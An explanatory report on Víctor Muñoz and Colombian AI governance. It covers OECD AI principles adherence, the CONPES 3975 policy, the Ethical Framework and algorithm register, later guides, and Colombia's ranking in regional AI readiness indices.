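# Víctor Muñoz on international AI principles and AI governance in Latin America

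## Muñoz's role and Colombia's commitments to international AI principles

Víctor Muñoz is a Colombian industrial engineer, technology investor and former official who directed the national government's policy on digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) under President Iván Duque, from 2018 to 2022. Since leaving office, he has argued in his writing that Latin American governments should build capable public institutions before they pass detailed AI laws. Colombia is the obvious place to test that advice because, during Muñoz's years in government, it adhered to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income democracies that sets policy standards, approved a national AI policy and issued an ethical guide for public bodies. Muñoz was only partly responsible for these steps, since international organisations supplied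 much of the text and expertise and several Colombian offices shared the work.

### From technology companies to the presidency

Muñoz came to government from business. He has spent more than 20 years in information technology and business process outsourcing (running back-office and customer services for other companies), according to the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank where he is a visiting fellow. He is also a faculty associate at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center lists SmartData, Fractal and Guarumo among the start-ups he co-founded and invested in.

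Duque appointed Muñoz the Colombian government's first chief information officer in 2018. Muñoz also served as presidential counsellor for economic matters and digital transformation, according to *AI Experience*, a conference programme from the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF). In 2021 he became head of the Administrative Department of the Presidency, a post of ministerial rank. By then AI was one of his many responsibilities. According to *Víctor Muñoz*, a short biography from Aspen Digital, he coordinated the Covid-19 vaccination plan, the economic recovery and the implementation of the peace agreement, while acting as secretary to the council of ministers.

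Aspen Digital also credits Muñoz with leading the national policy on AI. In its profile *Armando Guio-Espanol*, however, the OECD's AI website credits Guío, a Colombian lawyer, with designing the country's first AI strategy and leading the development of its Ethical Framework, the guide for public bodies. Both accounts can be true if Muñoz was the political sponsor and Guío the main drafter, which is the most likely reading.

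Muñoz's current work gives him a financial stake in how governments regulate AI. He is a partner in Argia, a consultancy on green technology and economics, and an operating partner at the venture capital fund EWA Capital. He has invested his own money in more than 25 start-ups and sits on the board of SmartData & Automation. Rules that make technology products slower or more expensive to launch would affect companies like these. His partner at Argia, Ángel Melguizo, advises large telecommunications and media companies and used to run regulatory affairs for AT&T's Latin American television unit, according to the M360 Series conference biography *Ángel Melguizo*.

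The consultancy's recent work is directly about digital investment. In August 2026, Balmaseda, Melguizo and Muñoz estimated in *Infraestructuras digitales y sostenibilidad 4.0* that Latin America's output in 2035 would be 15.4% above its baseline if the region captured a quarter of world demand for advanced computing and had enough electricity to serve it. Without that electricity, the gain would be about half as large. They favour a single window for permits, and tax incentives that depend on verifiable environmental performance. None of this refutes Muñoz's views on regulation, but they need checking against evidence from people with less at stake. So does his account of the Duque years, because he chairs the board of Fundación I+D, which Duque and his wife lead (Semana, *Hay que tener cuidado al usar la inteligencia artificial como un psicólogo*, 2026).

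### What the OECD AI Principles commit a government to

Ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in Paris on 22 May 2019. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in the life of an AI system, including organisations that only operate one, such as a ministry that uses AI software to screen benefit claims. The second makes five recommendations to governments as policymakers.

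The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In May 2024 it made broader changes, mostly to the principles.

| Principle | What AI actors should do | Main changes in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Seek benefits for people and the planet, and reduce inequalities | Explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
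| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight | Misinformation that AI amplifies; misuse, whether deliberate or not |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the result | A clearer account of what information to provide |
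| Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems working properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse | Means to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
| Accountability | Answer for the system's proper functioning, according to one's role | Fuller duties to keep records and manage risk, moved here from elsewhere in the text |

The OECD's recommendations to governments emphasize building capacity as much as regulation. They call on governments to invest in research, widen access to data, computing power and connectivity, train people to use AI, and support workers whom it displaces. They also call for cooperation across borders, including measuring AI in ways that allow comparison between countries. On regulation, the OECD recommends that governments consider controlled settings in which developers can test systems, and that they review existing rules "as appropriate".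 The 2024 revision put more emphasis on making different countries' rules work together. The OECD (2024) announced that the principles had 47 adherents by then, including the European Union. Adherents are governments or other authorities that have formally accepted the text, whether or not they belong to the OECD.

Adhering to the OECD's AI principles creates no legal duty. The principles are a Recommendation, which expresses a "political commitment" with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind every member that does not abstain. A government that does nothing to implement the principles faces no fine or court case, but an OECD committee must periodically report to the organisation's Council on implementation. In 2024 the committee concluded that adherents were putting the principles into effect. Member governments sit on the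 committee, so its conclusion is not equivalent to an outside audit.

The OECD defends this arrangement in the OECD.AI article *Evolving with innovation*, arguing that countries with different laws and resources can each adapt the principles at a manageable pace. When it launched the principles, the OECD (2019) pointed out that its privacy guidelines, also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Non-binding principles like these can become law, but only where a legislature decides to enact them. The European Union, an adherent, has built the OECD's definition of an AI system into binding legislation. Another adherent may issue only guidance and still be in good standing. The principles are consistent with both Muñoz's preference for institutions first and an early, detailed statute, so neither side of that dispute can cite them as support.

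### How Colombia adhered

Colombia accepted the OECD's AI principles on the first day, as one of six non-members that the OECD listed alongside its 36 member countries. The others were Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Unusually among the six, Colombia already had an invitation to join the OECD, issued in May 2018. It became the 37th member on 28 April 2020, after a process that began in 2013, according to the OECD (2020).

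Because of that timing, the signature is weak evidence of any special Colombian commitment to AI ethics. The accession terms in the Congreso de la República's *Ley 1950 de 2019* (2019) required Colombia to state its position on new OECD legal instruments within three months of their adoption. This applied to everything the OECD adopted between the invitation and full membership, including the AI Recommendation. Colombia could have declined or attached conditions, as it had done with older OECD instruments on taxation and chemicals. But it had just been through reviews by 23 OECD committees, as the OECD (2020) recalled on the day of accession, and so had little reason to refuse a text without legal force.

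The signing is even weaker evidence about Muñoz. The government's announcement, preserved in Ámbito Jurídico's *Colombia se adhiere a acuerdo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, lists the delegation in Paris as trade minister José Manuel Restrepo, national planning director Gloria Alonso and deputy minister for the digital economy Jehudi Castro Sierra. Castro, the only Colombian quoted, presented adherence as part of an effort to make the country a pioneer in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices. The announcement does not mention Muñoz, and the credit for the signature belongs to others. Signing also did not set Colombia apart from its neighbours for long, since the OECD's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* counts seven adherents in Latin America and the Caribbean.

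### The national policy of November 2019

Muñoz's office appears more clearly in the national policy that followed on 8 November 2019. Colombia's council for economic and social policy, CONPES, approves policy papers that assign work across ministries. The council's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), usually cited as CONPES 3975, set out a five-year programme costing about 121.6 billion pesos. The programme aimed to remove barriers to digital technology in companies and the state, encourage innovation, train people, and prepare the country for the economic and social effects of AI.

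Three bodies prepared the paper: the planning department, the ministry of information technologies and the Administrative Department of the Presidency, which Muñoz did not yet head. His own office, the presidential advisory office for economic affairs and digital transformation, was one of the bodies required to help carry out the policy. Others included the planning department, the tax authority and the ministries of finance, labour, trade and information technologies. This shared responsibility does not quite fit biographies that describe Muñoz simply as the policy's leader, though as an adviser close to the president he may have had more influence than the list of institutions shows.

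CONPES cited the OECD on combining innovation with trust, human rights and democratic values, but its own 14 principles had a rather different emphasis. Most of the OECD's values, including non-discrimination, transparency, security and privacy, are grouped in a single principle, the seventh, which describes them as ethical challenges for the state to discuss with business and academia. Another principle concerns including the poor and rural areas. Much of the rest is about creating a market. Colombia was to become a "laboratory" for its own AI market and attract foreign specialists, and the state was to become one of the big customers for AI.

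Two of the 14 principles are directly relevant to the later argument about legislation. The third requires any regulation that affects AI development to come with evidence that the state needs to intervene. The fourth calls for regulatory experiments and oversight proportional to risk. The OECD also recommends experimentation, but it does not require regulators to show that intervention is needed. CONPES wanted to protect Colombians while avoiding "regulaciones excesivas" (excessive regulation), so the caution about early rules that Muñoz now recommends to the region was already official Colombian policy in 2019.

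### What each international organisation supplied

In addition to the text, the OECD opened the AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) in February 2020, a public website where governments post their AI strategies and projects and can compare them with those of other countries. It has since added practical aids, most recently an AI Policy Toolkit that helps governments find examples from elsewhere and adapt them to local conditions. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes the toolkit as non-prescriptive.

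CAF funded experts and technical assistance for Colombia's AI policy. The assistance began in 2019 and included support for the Ethical Framework, which other institutions also backed. In December 2021 CAF (2021) announced support for a mission of international experts to draw up a roadmap for the policy. Sandra Cortesi of the Berkman Klein Center led the mission, which the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) and the World Bank also backed. Guío also worked as a CAF consultant, and in that role led the design of what the Berkman Klein Center's *Armando Guio Español* calls the first governmental AI council in Latin America and the Caribbean.

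Through fAIr LAC, its regional programme on responsible AI, the IDB adopted the OECD's AI principles rather than writing its own, according to the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*. The IDB and the OECD also produced a technical toolkit that guides public-sector teams from planning and data collection to monitoring a system in use. CAF joined fAIr LAC in 2021. When the OECD, the IDB and CAF endorse Colombia's approach, they are therefore largely judging it against the same principles, and partly against work they funded or helped produce.

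UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, too late to shape CONPES 3975, but it influenced what Colombia did afterwards. The International Science Council (2025) describes the country's approach as following both OECD and UNESCO principles. According to Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy*, a later government's AI policy, with 106 actions planned up to 2030, also draws on both. In 2025, UNESCO assessed Colombia's readiness to apply the Recommendation.

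### How reporting to the OECD changed behaviour

If adherence carries no penalty, it has to affect what ministries do in some other way. The best account of how this happened in Colombia is *How the OECD AI Policy Observatory has shaped Colombia* (Guío, 2021), published in July 2021, when Guío was advising on the country's strategy. According to Guío, before the government began posting its AI initiatives on the OECD's website, each agency followed its own goals and had its own idea of progress. The public list gave them a common one. Several agencies came to regard the initiatives on it as "a commitment to the global community". The presidency, the ministries and the planning department began to meet periodically to discuss them. Before that, Guío wrote, it had been difficult to arrange even one such meeting.

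Guío also found it much easier to convince the Colombian government and CAF that the Ethical Framework was worth doing when he could point to the observatory's international audience. In Peru, where he was also advising, he encouraged the team by telling them how good their work would look on its site. Comparing their policies with those of other countries helped his Colombian colleagues see which were new and which needed more work.

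This mechanism is plausible and would counter the complaint that non-binding principles change nothing, but the evidence for it is Guío's testimony alone. He was assessing a strategy he had designed, on the website of the organisation he was praising, less than 18 months after the observatory opened. He did not say how often the agencies met, or name an initiative that an agency completed because it was on the list. Colombia still reports to the observatory, whose current database, *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, includes a Colombian system called RADAR that flags unusual health-insurance claims for human review. It is harder to tell whether the meetings also continued after the Duque government.

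Governments concerned with their reputation also have an incentive to favor whatever is easiest to display. They supply their own entries to the observatory, and an entry can overstate a country's actual policy. Mexico's entries included an AI agenda that a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups had issued in 2020. When the OECD and CAF asked the Mexican government whether it had adopted that agenda as official policy, they could not get a clear answer.

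## How Colombia turned the principles into tools for public bodies

Posting initiatives on an OECD website left open what a Colombian ministry should do differently when it bought or built an AI system. Muñoz, Tamayo and Guío made the fullest attempt at an answer in *The Colombian case*, a 2021 paper financed by a research centre at Argentina's University of San Andrés. The paper presents Colombia's Ethical Framework as the first document in Latin America to take a practical approach to ethical AI. Its arguments are the joint work of all three authors.

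### Why signed principles do not become practice

Several Latin American governments had adopted the OECD AI Principles by then, but most of the region had no clear plan for applying them. Muñoz and colleagues doubted that principles alone would achieve much. They cited research by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, which found no evidence that codes of ethics influence software developers' decisions. They also warned of "ethics washing", in which statements of principle multiply while unethical uses of AI continue.

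They gave five reasons for the gap. The most basic is that there is no agreed definition of an ethical AI system, so a ministry cannot easily check whether it has one. Many systems are also opaque, so officials cannot see how the inputs lead to the outputs. Policymakers who care about ethics are cut off from developers, whose priorities are innovation and growth. Engineers learn little about ethics in their training. The principles also usually come without practical tools or any means of holding people to account. A government guide can supply tools fairly quickly, but it cannot make a supplier's software transparent or change how engineers are trained.

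They argued that opacity is worse in Latin America because most AI development happens elsewhere and governments come to depend on private systems they do not understand. Their example, the Uruguayan government's use of such a system to allocate police resources, was out of date. Guío had already reported in the Framework's discussion draft, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020), that Uruguay's interior ministry had dropped its crime-prediction software, PredPol, in less than three years. The ministry replaced it with statistical tools that its own staff had built and that proved more useful, so the case supports competent public institutions more than it supports an ethical guide.

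### Collaborative governance

As the remedy, Muñoz and colleagues proposed "collaborative governance", a term they took from the public policy scholars Donahue and Zeckhauser. Under this approach, the state and private actors, including NGOs and civil society as well as companies, decide together on both the goal and the means. In an ordinary contract, by contrast, the government sets the goal and a company helps to reach it.

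They claimed five advantages for this approach. The state learns what companies know about a fast-moving technology. Its decisions gain legitimacy in areas where people might object to government acting alone. Policy can keep pace with technical change. Companies avoid spending research money on products that regulators will later restrict, and customers are more willing to accept products built around human needs. The last two mainly benefit business, and they supported all five with general writing on partnerships and regulation rather than results in Colombia.

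Companies that help write their own standards could make them undemanding. Muñoz and colleagues did not discuss this at length, though they warned that citizens with more resources tend to have more influence in joint policymaking. They also recommended policy prototyping, in which companies test a draft rule in a controlled setting so that officials can see its costs and effects before adopting it. They wanted Colombia to use this method to adapt the Framework, by then a guide for the public sector, for private companies.

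### How the Framework came about

CAF commissioned the Framework for Muñoz's presidential advisory office and hired Guío to write it. María Isabel Mejía supervised the work, and she, Muñoz and Carlos Santiso reviewed the text. The draft appeared in August 2020 as a contribution to a national debate, with a disclaimer that it did not represent the official views of CAF or the government. Guío argued that starting with ethics would disrupt innovation less than starting with regulation, and would give the state time to collect evidence that might later justify binding rules.

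International organisations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders then commented on the draft at a series of government roundtables, according to Muñoz and colleagues. Companies had a separate technical roundtable, where regulators heard which tools might hinder innovation. At another, universities pressed for more ethics teaching in AI courses.

The Administrative Department of the Presidency published the final version in 2021. Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, says Guío, Tamayo, Gómez and Mujica wrote it. So two of the three people who praised the Framework in *The Colombian case* had helped write it, and the third had reviewed the draft.

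### Nine principles and three dimensions

The 2020 draft had ten principles. The 2021 paper has nine, because it combines transparency with explanation. The nine correspond roughly to the OECD's five, as follows.

| Colombian principle | What the draft required | Closest OECD principle |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explanation | Full information on a system's design, workings and effects, in terms that people can understand | Transparency and explainability |
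| Privacy | No use of personal information, or profiling, without permission | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
| Human control | Full human control of decisions at first, with more autonomy as the technology matures | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
| Security | No harm to people's physical or mental health | Robustness, security and safety |
| Responsibility | Shared liability among designers, developers and users, unless the evidence points to only one of them | Accountability |
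| Non-discrimination | No results that damage a particular group or limit the rights of marginalised people | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
| Inclusion | Marginalised groups take part in design, use and evaluation | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Children's rights | Children's best interests come first | No separate principle; covered by human rights |
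| Social benefit | A clear social purpose, which can include lower costs or higher productivity | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

Colombia divided the OECD's broad principle on rights into several more specific ones, which helps officials apply them. It went further than the OECD on liability, where the OECD expects each actor to answer according to its role. It was weaker on the environment. The OECD asks for benefits to the planet as well as to people, but none of the ten principles in Colombia's draft is about environmental damage.

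Each principle covers the ethics of data, of algorithms and of practices, three dimensions that Guío took from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. For transparency, the data dimension means disclosing where the data came from and why the system needs them. The algorithm dimension means publishing the system's accuracy, its rates of false positives and false negatives, and the criteria behind its results. The practice dimension means saying who built the system and making their code of conduct public. This division is the most useful part of the design because it turns a word like "transparency" into separate questions for the people who collect data, write software and run a service.

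### The eight tools

Muñoz and colleagues credited the Framework with eight tools. Seven were already in the 2020 draft, which borrowed heavily from abroad:

- Algorithm assessment: a review of how far a system follows the principles. The model was a New Zealand survey, which found that most government agencies had no formal process for reviewing algorithms.
- Data cleaning: a search for errors, duplicates and prejudice in the data.
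- Smart explanation: an explanation of a system's decisions only where the benefits exceed the costs. A credit decision might justify the expense, but a smart toaster would not.
- Legitimacy assessment: a check that responsibility is traceable and results are fair, based on work by the World Wide Web Foundation.
- Risk management: a judgement of how likely and how severe any harm would be, following guidance from Singapore.
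- Internal codes of conduct for people who develop or use AI.
- Privacy impact assessments, before a body processes personal data.
- The algorithm register, which was not among the draft's tools.

The draft had 15 tools. The 2021 paper presents three of the others, on ethics education, reliable design and human rights in business, as recommendations. It omits the remaining five, including algorithm auditing. Auditing is the most serious omission because most of the eight tools rely on a public body to assess itself. Guío had noted that journalists and academics were doing audits piecemeal, often in breach of companies' terms of service, and had called for a more systematic and legal way to do them.

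He also wanted two technical checks to be compulsory before any system went into use. A confusion matrix counts a system's right and wrong answers by type. An F1 score combines precision (P), the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, with recall (R), the share of all relevant cases that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a fraud detector flags 50 claims, 40 of them fraudulent, and misses another 40 frauds. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. These figures are easy to compare, but a single score does not show whether the errors fall mainly on one group of people. The guide was also voluntary, so public bodies did not have to run the checks. Guío let each body choose the tools that suited it and conceded that none of them guaranteed success.

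### The algorithm register

The register was Colombia's main substitute for penalties. Colombia modelled it on the public registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki but meant it to cover the whole country. Muñoz and colleagues expected agencies to compete to look responsible because their entries would be public. Citizens could use the contact details to ask questions or complain, and officials would have to justify what they were doing.

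The Colombian Family Welfare Institute, which is in charge of adoptions, is a good test of this idea. Its psychosocial teams use an AI system when they interview people and families to judge whether they are suitable to adopt. The table, which does not come from the institute, illustrates what an entry might cover.

| Field in the register | What an entry for the adoption tool might cover |
|---|---|
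| Short description | Software that supports interviews with people who want to adopt |
| How the project uses AI | Whether the software transcribes answers, scores them or recommends a decision |
| Ethical risks and their mitigation | Prejudice in past decisions that the system learned from; a rule that staff make the final judgement |
| How the body ensures non-discrimination | A comparison of results by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation |
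| Contact details | An office that can answer a rejected applicant |

An entry like this would help a rejected applicant, who might not otherwise know that software was involved. But none of the fields covers accuracy or error rates, although the draft's transparency principle called for both, and a complaint through the register would not give the applicant a right to a new decision. The fields were the same for Agrosavia, the state-backed agricultural research corporation, which uses AI to analyse soil data and send farmers recommendations, even though a mistake in an adoption case could keep a child from a suitable home while one at Agrosavia might waste fertiliser.

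Competition over reputation also depends on nearly every public body taking part. An agency with a badly designed system has the most to lose from describing it honestly, and so the least reason to file an entry. Muñoz and colleagues were inconsistent about whether filing was mandatory. They wrote in one passage that public bodies "must report" their algorithms, and in another that the Framework only encourages them to do so.

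A presidential order gave the approach some extra authority. The Presidencia de la República's *Directiva Presidencial 03 de 2021*, issued on 15 March 2021, set guidelines on AI, cloud services, digital security and data for national executive bodies. It required those bodies to document decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in AI projects, according to a summary by the Universidad de los Andes. It applied only to the national executive, not to cities or courts.

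### An ethicist in the president's office

The government also planned an AI Task Force within the presidency to carry out the national policy and help public bodies use AI. One member was to be an ethicist, who would ensure that the projects the office took part in were ethical. Muñoz and colleagues suggested further duties, such as managing risks, monitoring systems in use and determining how much human involvement a decision needed.

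An ethicist who joins a project early can change its design, which a public register cannot do. But Colombia's ethicist would work for the same office that was promoting AI across the state, and the post's strongest powers were worded only as things the ethicist "could" do. Muñoz and colleagues compared the post with Singapore's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, but a government can ignore a single employee more easily than a council with several members.

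### Did the Framework change anything?

*The Colombian case* appeared too soon after the Framework to measure its results. Although Muñoz was still in government at the time, he and his colleagues conceded that most of the ethical principles in use in Latin America, including some of Colombia's, were not "actionable" because they came without a method for applying them. Their example of an actionable principle, human control, is unconvincing because they linked it to the register, and a public description of a system does not give anyone the power to stop it. They also concluded that the government should take "sturdier action" in regulating AI's ethical risks.

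Critics in the Colombian press were harsher, complaining that the Duque government had issued an ethical framework and other AI documents without evaluating their impact or gathering the opinions of local people. The second complaint goes too far if the discussion tables took place as described. But Muñoz and colleagues did not say how many people attended, who they were or which passages changed because of the discussions. They also did not mention any table for Indigenous or Afro-Colombian communities, although the Framework's principle of inclusion calls for marginalised groups to take part in designing AI systems. Later consultations were better documented. For the national AI policy of 2025, the planning department held working sessions with 137 participants and received about 1,000 written comments, according to UNESCO's *Colombia* (2025).

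The complaint about evaluation is much stronger. In 2020 Guío himself had asked for measures of the Framework's effect on the use of AI and of harm to citizens' fundamental rights. There is no good public evidence that the government produced them, no reliable count of how many bodies used the register, and no evidence that it is still running. The OECD's policy database lists a Colombian dashboard for applying the ethical principles (*Dashboard para la implementación de los Principios Éticos de IA*), but the entry does not show whether agencies use it. Outside help was available. According to fAIr LAC's *Colombia*, the first objective of the IDB's Colombian hub was to support the Framework's implementation. Without figures on use or results, the claim that publicity could replace penalties remains untested.

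UNESCO's assessment, published in October 2025, suggests the gap persisted. UNESCO found that Colombia had useful laws on privacy and access to public information, but no public authority for AI, and that its AI policies did not bind public bodies. It recommended that the government evaluate how it carries out those policies and create indicators for the ethical adoption of AI. The presidency helped organise the assessment, and two ministries and the planning department reviewed the text, so hostility to the government cannot explain these findings.

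According to the same assessment, the government's own tracking system rated the 2019 national policy, CONPES 3975, as 98.75% complete. The system measures progress on planned actions, so publishing an ethical framework counts as progress even if no ministry then changes how it uses AI.

### The guide that followed

President Gustavo Petro's government later issued its own guide for national public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA* (Gobierno de Colombia). The guide cites UNESCO's completed assessment. The law firm OlarteMoure had summarised the guide by 19 January 2026, in *Use of artificial intelligence in the Colombian public sector* (2026). The presidency drew the guide's principles from the OECD, the United Nations, UNESCO and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It did not list Colombia's own Framework as a model, which fits the critics' earlier impression that Petro's government wanted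 to start from scratch.

Much of the 2020 draft's substance still survived in the new guide, which has six principles: human centrality and the public good; transparency, explainability and accountability; equity and non-discrimination; privacy, data governance and security; robustness and reliability; and environmental sustainability and social well-being. Human control and social benefit are now mostly part of the first principle. Children's rights no longer have their own principle, though the privacy section calls for special attention to children. The environment, missing from the draft, now has a prominent place. The six principles are a minimum, and each public body is supposed to add its own.

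The bigger change is in the safeguards. Gobierno de Colombia recommends ethics committees to review projects, records of model versions and training data, checks on a system's effects after launch, and ways for citizens to seek redress. For high-risk systems, it says an algorithmic impact assessment should be compulsory before use. A rejected adoption applicant would learn much more from these measures than from the register's short description, and the redress channels could help get a bad decision reversed.

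The guide is still not binding on ministries. The presidency calls it an indispensable step towards binding regulation. This brings official policy closer to critics who had wanted legal obligations sooner, a position taken in the Colombian law article *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio para la inteligencia* (2023). In 2020 Guío had presented ethical guidance as a way to gather evidence before regulating. Five years later the government was preparing to regulate with very little evidence of how the first guide had worked.

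## Colombia's claim to regional leadership and what the rankings show

Colombia gained a reputation as Latin America's leader in AI policy without much evidence that its Ethical Framework had changed how ministries behaved. People who call the country a leader can mean that it acted first, that its policy documents are the best developed, or that it is the most capable of building and using AI. The evidence is fairly good that its documents were the best developed, at least up to 2022, but mixed that it acted first and weak that it is the most capable.

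### Who said that Colombia leads

When Muñoz, Tamayo and Guío called the Ethical Framework a regional first, they meant only that no earlier guide had taken a practical approach. According to the OECD, Mexico, not Colombia, was the first country in the region to publish a national AI strategy. Fabrizio Scrollini, who directed the Latin American Open Data Initiative, wrote in Miller and Stirling's *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* that only Mexico and Uruguay had AI policies or were developing them. Colombia approved its own in November of that year.

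Few statements on this subject by Muñoz alone survive from 2018 to 2022. He co-wrote the 2021 paper, and it was Jehudi Castro, the deputy minister, who called Colombia a pioneer in 2019. There is no good basis for saying that Muñoz personally claimed Colombia was the most capable country in the region.

Uruguay's government also claimed the title. Its investment promotion agency, Uruguay XXI, published *Uruguay, regional leader in Artificial Intelligence* after the country came second in Latin America, behind Mexico, in the 2019 index.

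### The OECD and CAF report of 2022

The best support for Colombia's claim is the OECD and CAF's March 2022 report on AI in the public sector. From the summer of 2020, they interviewed senior officials, surveyed the agency in charge of digital government in each country and did their own research. They looked at strategies, ethical safeguards, leadership, data, skills, funding and infrastructure. Each government then had two periods of several weeks to comment on the findings and add information. Much of the evidence therefore came from governments describing their own work.

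The OECD named Colombia and Uruguay as the region's leaders, with well-considered strategies and approaches "implemented to some extent". It judged Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru to be strongly committed but at a lower level of maturity. Mexico, a former leader, now seemed unclear about its priorities. The OECD suggested that Colombia could guide a joint regional effort on ethics and trustworthiness, Uruguay on data strategy, Chile on using outside expertise, Brazil on making systems work together, and Argentina on experimentation.

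This praise is limited. The OECD wrote that its comparisons were "not intended to serve as a ranking". It also found that most of the region's AI strategies lacked time frames, funding mechanisms and ways to monitor progress.

CAF also had a stake in the report's verdict, because it had commissioned the Ethical Framework. Carlos Santiso and María Isabel Mejía, who guided the report for CAF, had both worked on the framework. OECD staff drafted the report, so CAF's involvement does not make the verdict wrong, but the report recommended Colombia as a guide to others specifically on ethics.

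The press made the result sound broader. Infobae, a Latin American news site, reported that Colombia shared first place with Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, followed by Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica and Peru "according to each category". The OECD did compare countries by category, which may be where this list came from, but overall it placed Chile a level below Colombia and was doubtful about Mexico. Infobae also called the Ethical Framework "regulations", although it was a voluntary guide. The Colombian government welcomed the report as recognition of the work and talent in the country's technology sector, although the OECD and CAF had assessed the public sector.

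### How the Government AI Readiness Index works

Oxford Insights, the British consultancy behind the index, has changed its method several times. The first edition, in 2017, covered only OECD members, so Colombia did not appear until 2019. That year Miller and Stirling used 11 indicators, including whether a country had a privacy law, whether it had an AI strategy, and its number of AI start-ups. They converted each indicator to a scale from zero to one and added them up with equal weight. Countries lost points for missing data. *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) introduced a new method with 33 indicators.

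By 2022 there were 39. Rogerson, Hankins and colleagues (2022), in *Government AI Readiness Index 2022*, grouped them into ten dimensions and three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. They put most indicators on a scale from 0 to 100 with this formula:

score = 100 × (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here x is the country's figure, and the minimum and maximum are the ends of the indicator's scale. They then averaged the indicators in each dimension, the dimensions in each pillar and finally the three pillars. Where a figure was missing, they usually used the average for countries in the same region and income group. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) kept this structure but replaced four of the indicators.

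Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed what the index measures in the 2025 edition. Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, using 69 indicators in six pillars. Oxford Insights released this edition in December 2025 with incorrect scores and ranks, then replaced it in January 2026. The table uses the corrected version.

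| Edition | Colombia's rank | Score | Place in Latin America and the Caribbean | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 44th of 194 | 5.945 out of 10 | 5th | First edition to include Colombia |
| 2022 | 47th of 181 | 59.38 out of 100 | 3rd | Not comparable with 2019: new method from 2020, with more changes since |
| 2023 | 53rd of 193 | 57.85 out of 100 | 4th | Roughly comparable with 2022: four indicators replaced, 12 more countries |
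| 2025 | 64th of 195 | About 56.0 out of 100 | 6th | Not comparable with earlier editions: new question, pillars and weights |

The 2025 score is an estimate, because the ranking table in that edition lists only pillar scores. Iida and colleagues give totals for some countries in their text. The totals for Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Peru match, to within a hundredth of a point, a weighted average of the pillar scores, with weights of 25% each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. The same weights give Colombia 56.02.

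Only the 2022 and 2023 rankings in the table are comparable, and even between those years a change in method probably explains part of Colombia's drop. The table therefore does not show a steady fall of 20 places. Colombia's government score rose slightly in 2023, while its score for data and infrastructure fell by 5.5 points. Oxford Insights had just stopped counting large cloud providers in that pillar and started counting supercomputers, and Chile's score there also fell, by 6.6 points.

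Colombia's rank among its neighbours is a better guide, since a new method applies to them too. Its best result in these editions was third, in December 2022, four months after the Duque government left office.

### What a published strategy is worth

Colombia did lead Latin America and the Caribbean in one part of the index, the government pillar, where it scored just ahead of Chile in both 2022 and 2023. Some of that score came simply from having the right documents.

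The government pillar made up a third of the total score and had four equally weighted dimensions. One dimension had a single indicator, whether the country had a national AI strategy, so having one added 8.3 points out of 100. A national ethics framework was one of five indicators in another dimension and added 1.7 points. Together, the two could add ten points, while spending on research and development could add at most 2.2.

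If Colombia had full marks for both documents in 2023, losing those ten points would have lowered its score from 57.85 to 47.85 and its rank from 53rd to 75th. In 2022, Mexico outscored Colombia on the technology sector (38.85 to 35.05) and on data and infrastructure (73.45 to 68.81). But Rogerson and colleagues found neither a national AI strategy nor ethics principles there, and Mexico finished 15 places below Colombia.

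Counting strategies is reasonable in an index of readiness, because a government with no plan will find it harder to coordinate its agencies, but the count cannot show that the strategies work. Colombia would have received the same points for its Ethical Framework even if no ministry had ever used it. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* explained that the index covers what a government needs before it can implement AI, not the implementation itself. Some journalists missed this distinction. Nearshore Americas' *Chile Leads LATAM’s Way in AI-Enabled Public Services* presented the 2022 results as evidence that Chile, Brazil and Colombia were leaders in using AI to deliver services.

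The 2025 edition depends less on documents, and Colombia does worse in it. The weights below are the estimates described above.

| Pillar in 2025 | Estimated weight | Colombia's score | Place in the region | Highest score in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 80.50 | 3rd | Chile, 92.50 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 53.74 | 4th | Brazil, 65.50 |
| Governance | 15% | 67.13 | 6th | Argentina, 84.69 |
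| Public sector adoption | 15% | 70.70 | 7th | Brazil, 94.78 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 35.33 | 3rd | Brazil, 46.57 |
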